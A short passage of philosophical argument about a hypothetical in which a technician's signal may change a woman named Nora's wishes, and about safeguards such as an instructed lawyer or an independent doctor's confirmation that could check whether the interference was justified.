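Because the signal might remove Nora's wish to object, she could instruct a lawyer beforehand and authorize the lawyer to pursue the complaint even if she lost interest in it. But the changed Nora might want to dismiss the lawyer, as clients ordinarily may. One solution would be to limit the lawyer's task to finding out whether the interference was justified. That inquiry could expose a dishonest technician and protect the next visitor without forcing Nora to take her faith back.

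Nora can't use any of these safeguards in the corridor, but the hospital could have prepared for such an emergency by requiring a doctor from another ward to check the charts and confirm over the intercom that the patients were real. If the technician could have called that doctor and chose not to, he has less reason to complain when Nora doesn't believe him. If the doctor does confirm it, Nora can no longer defend jamming the transmitter by arguing that the patients probably don't exist.
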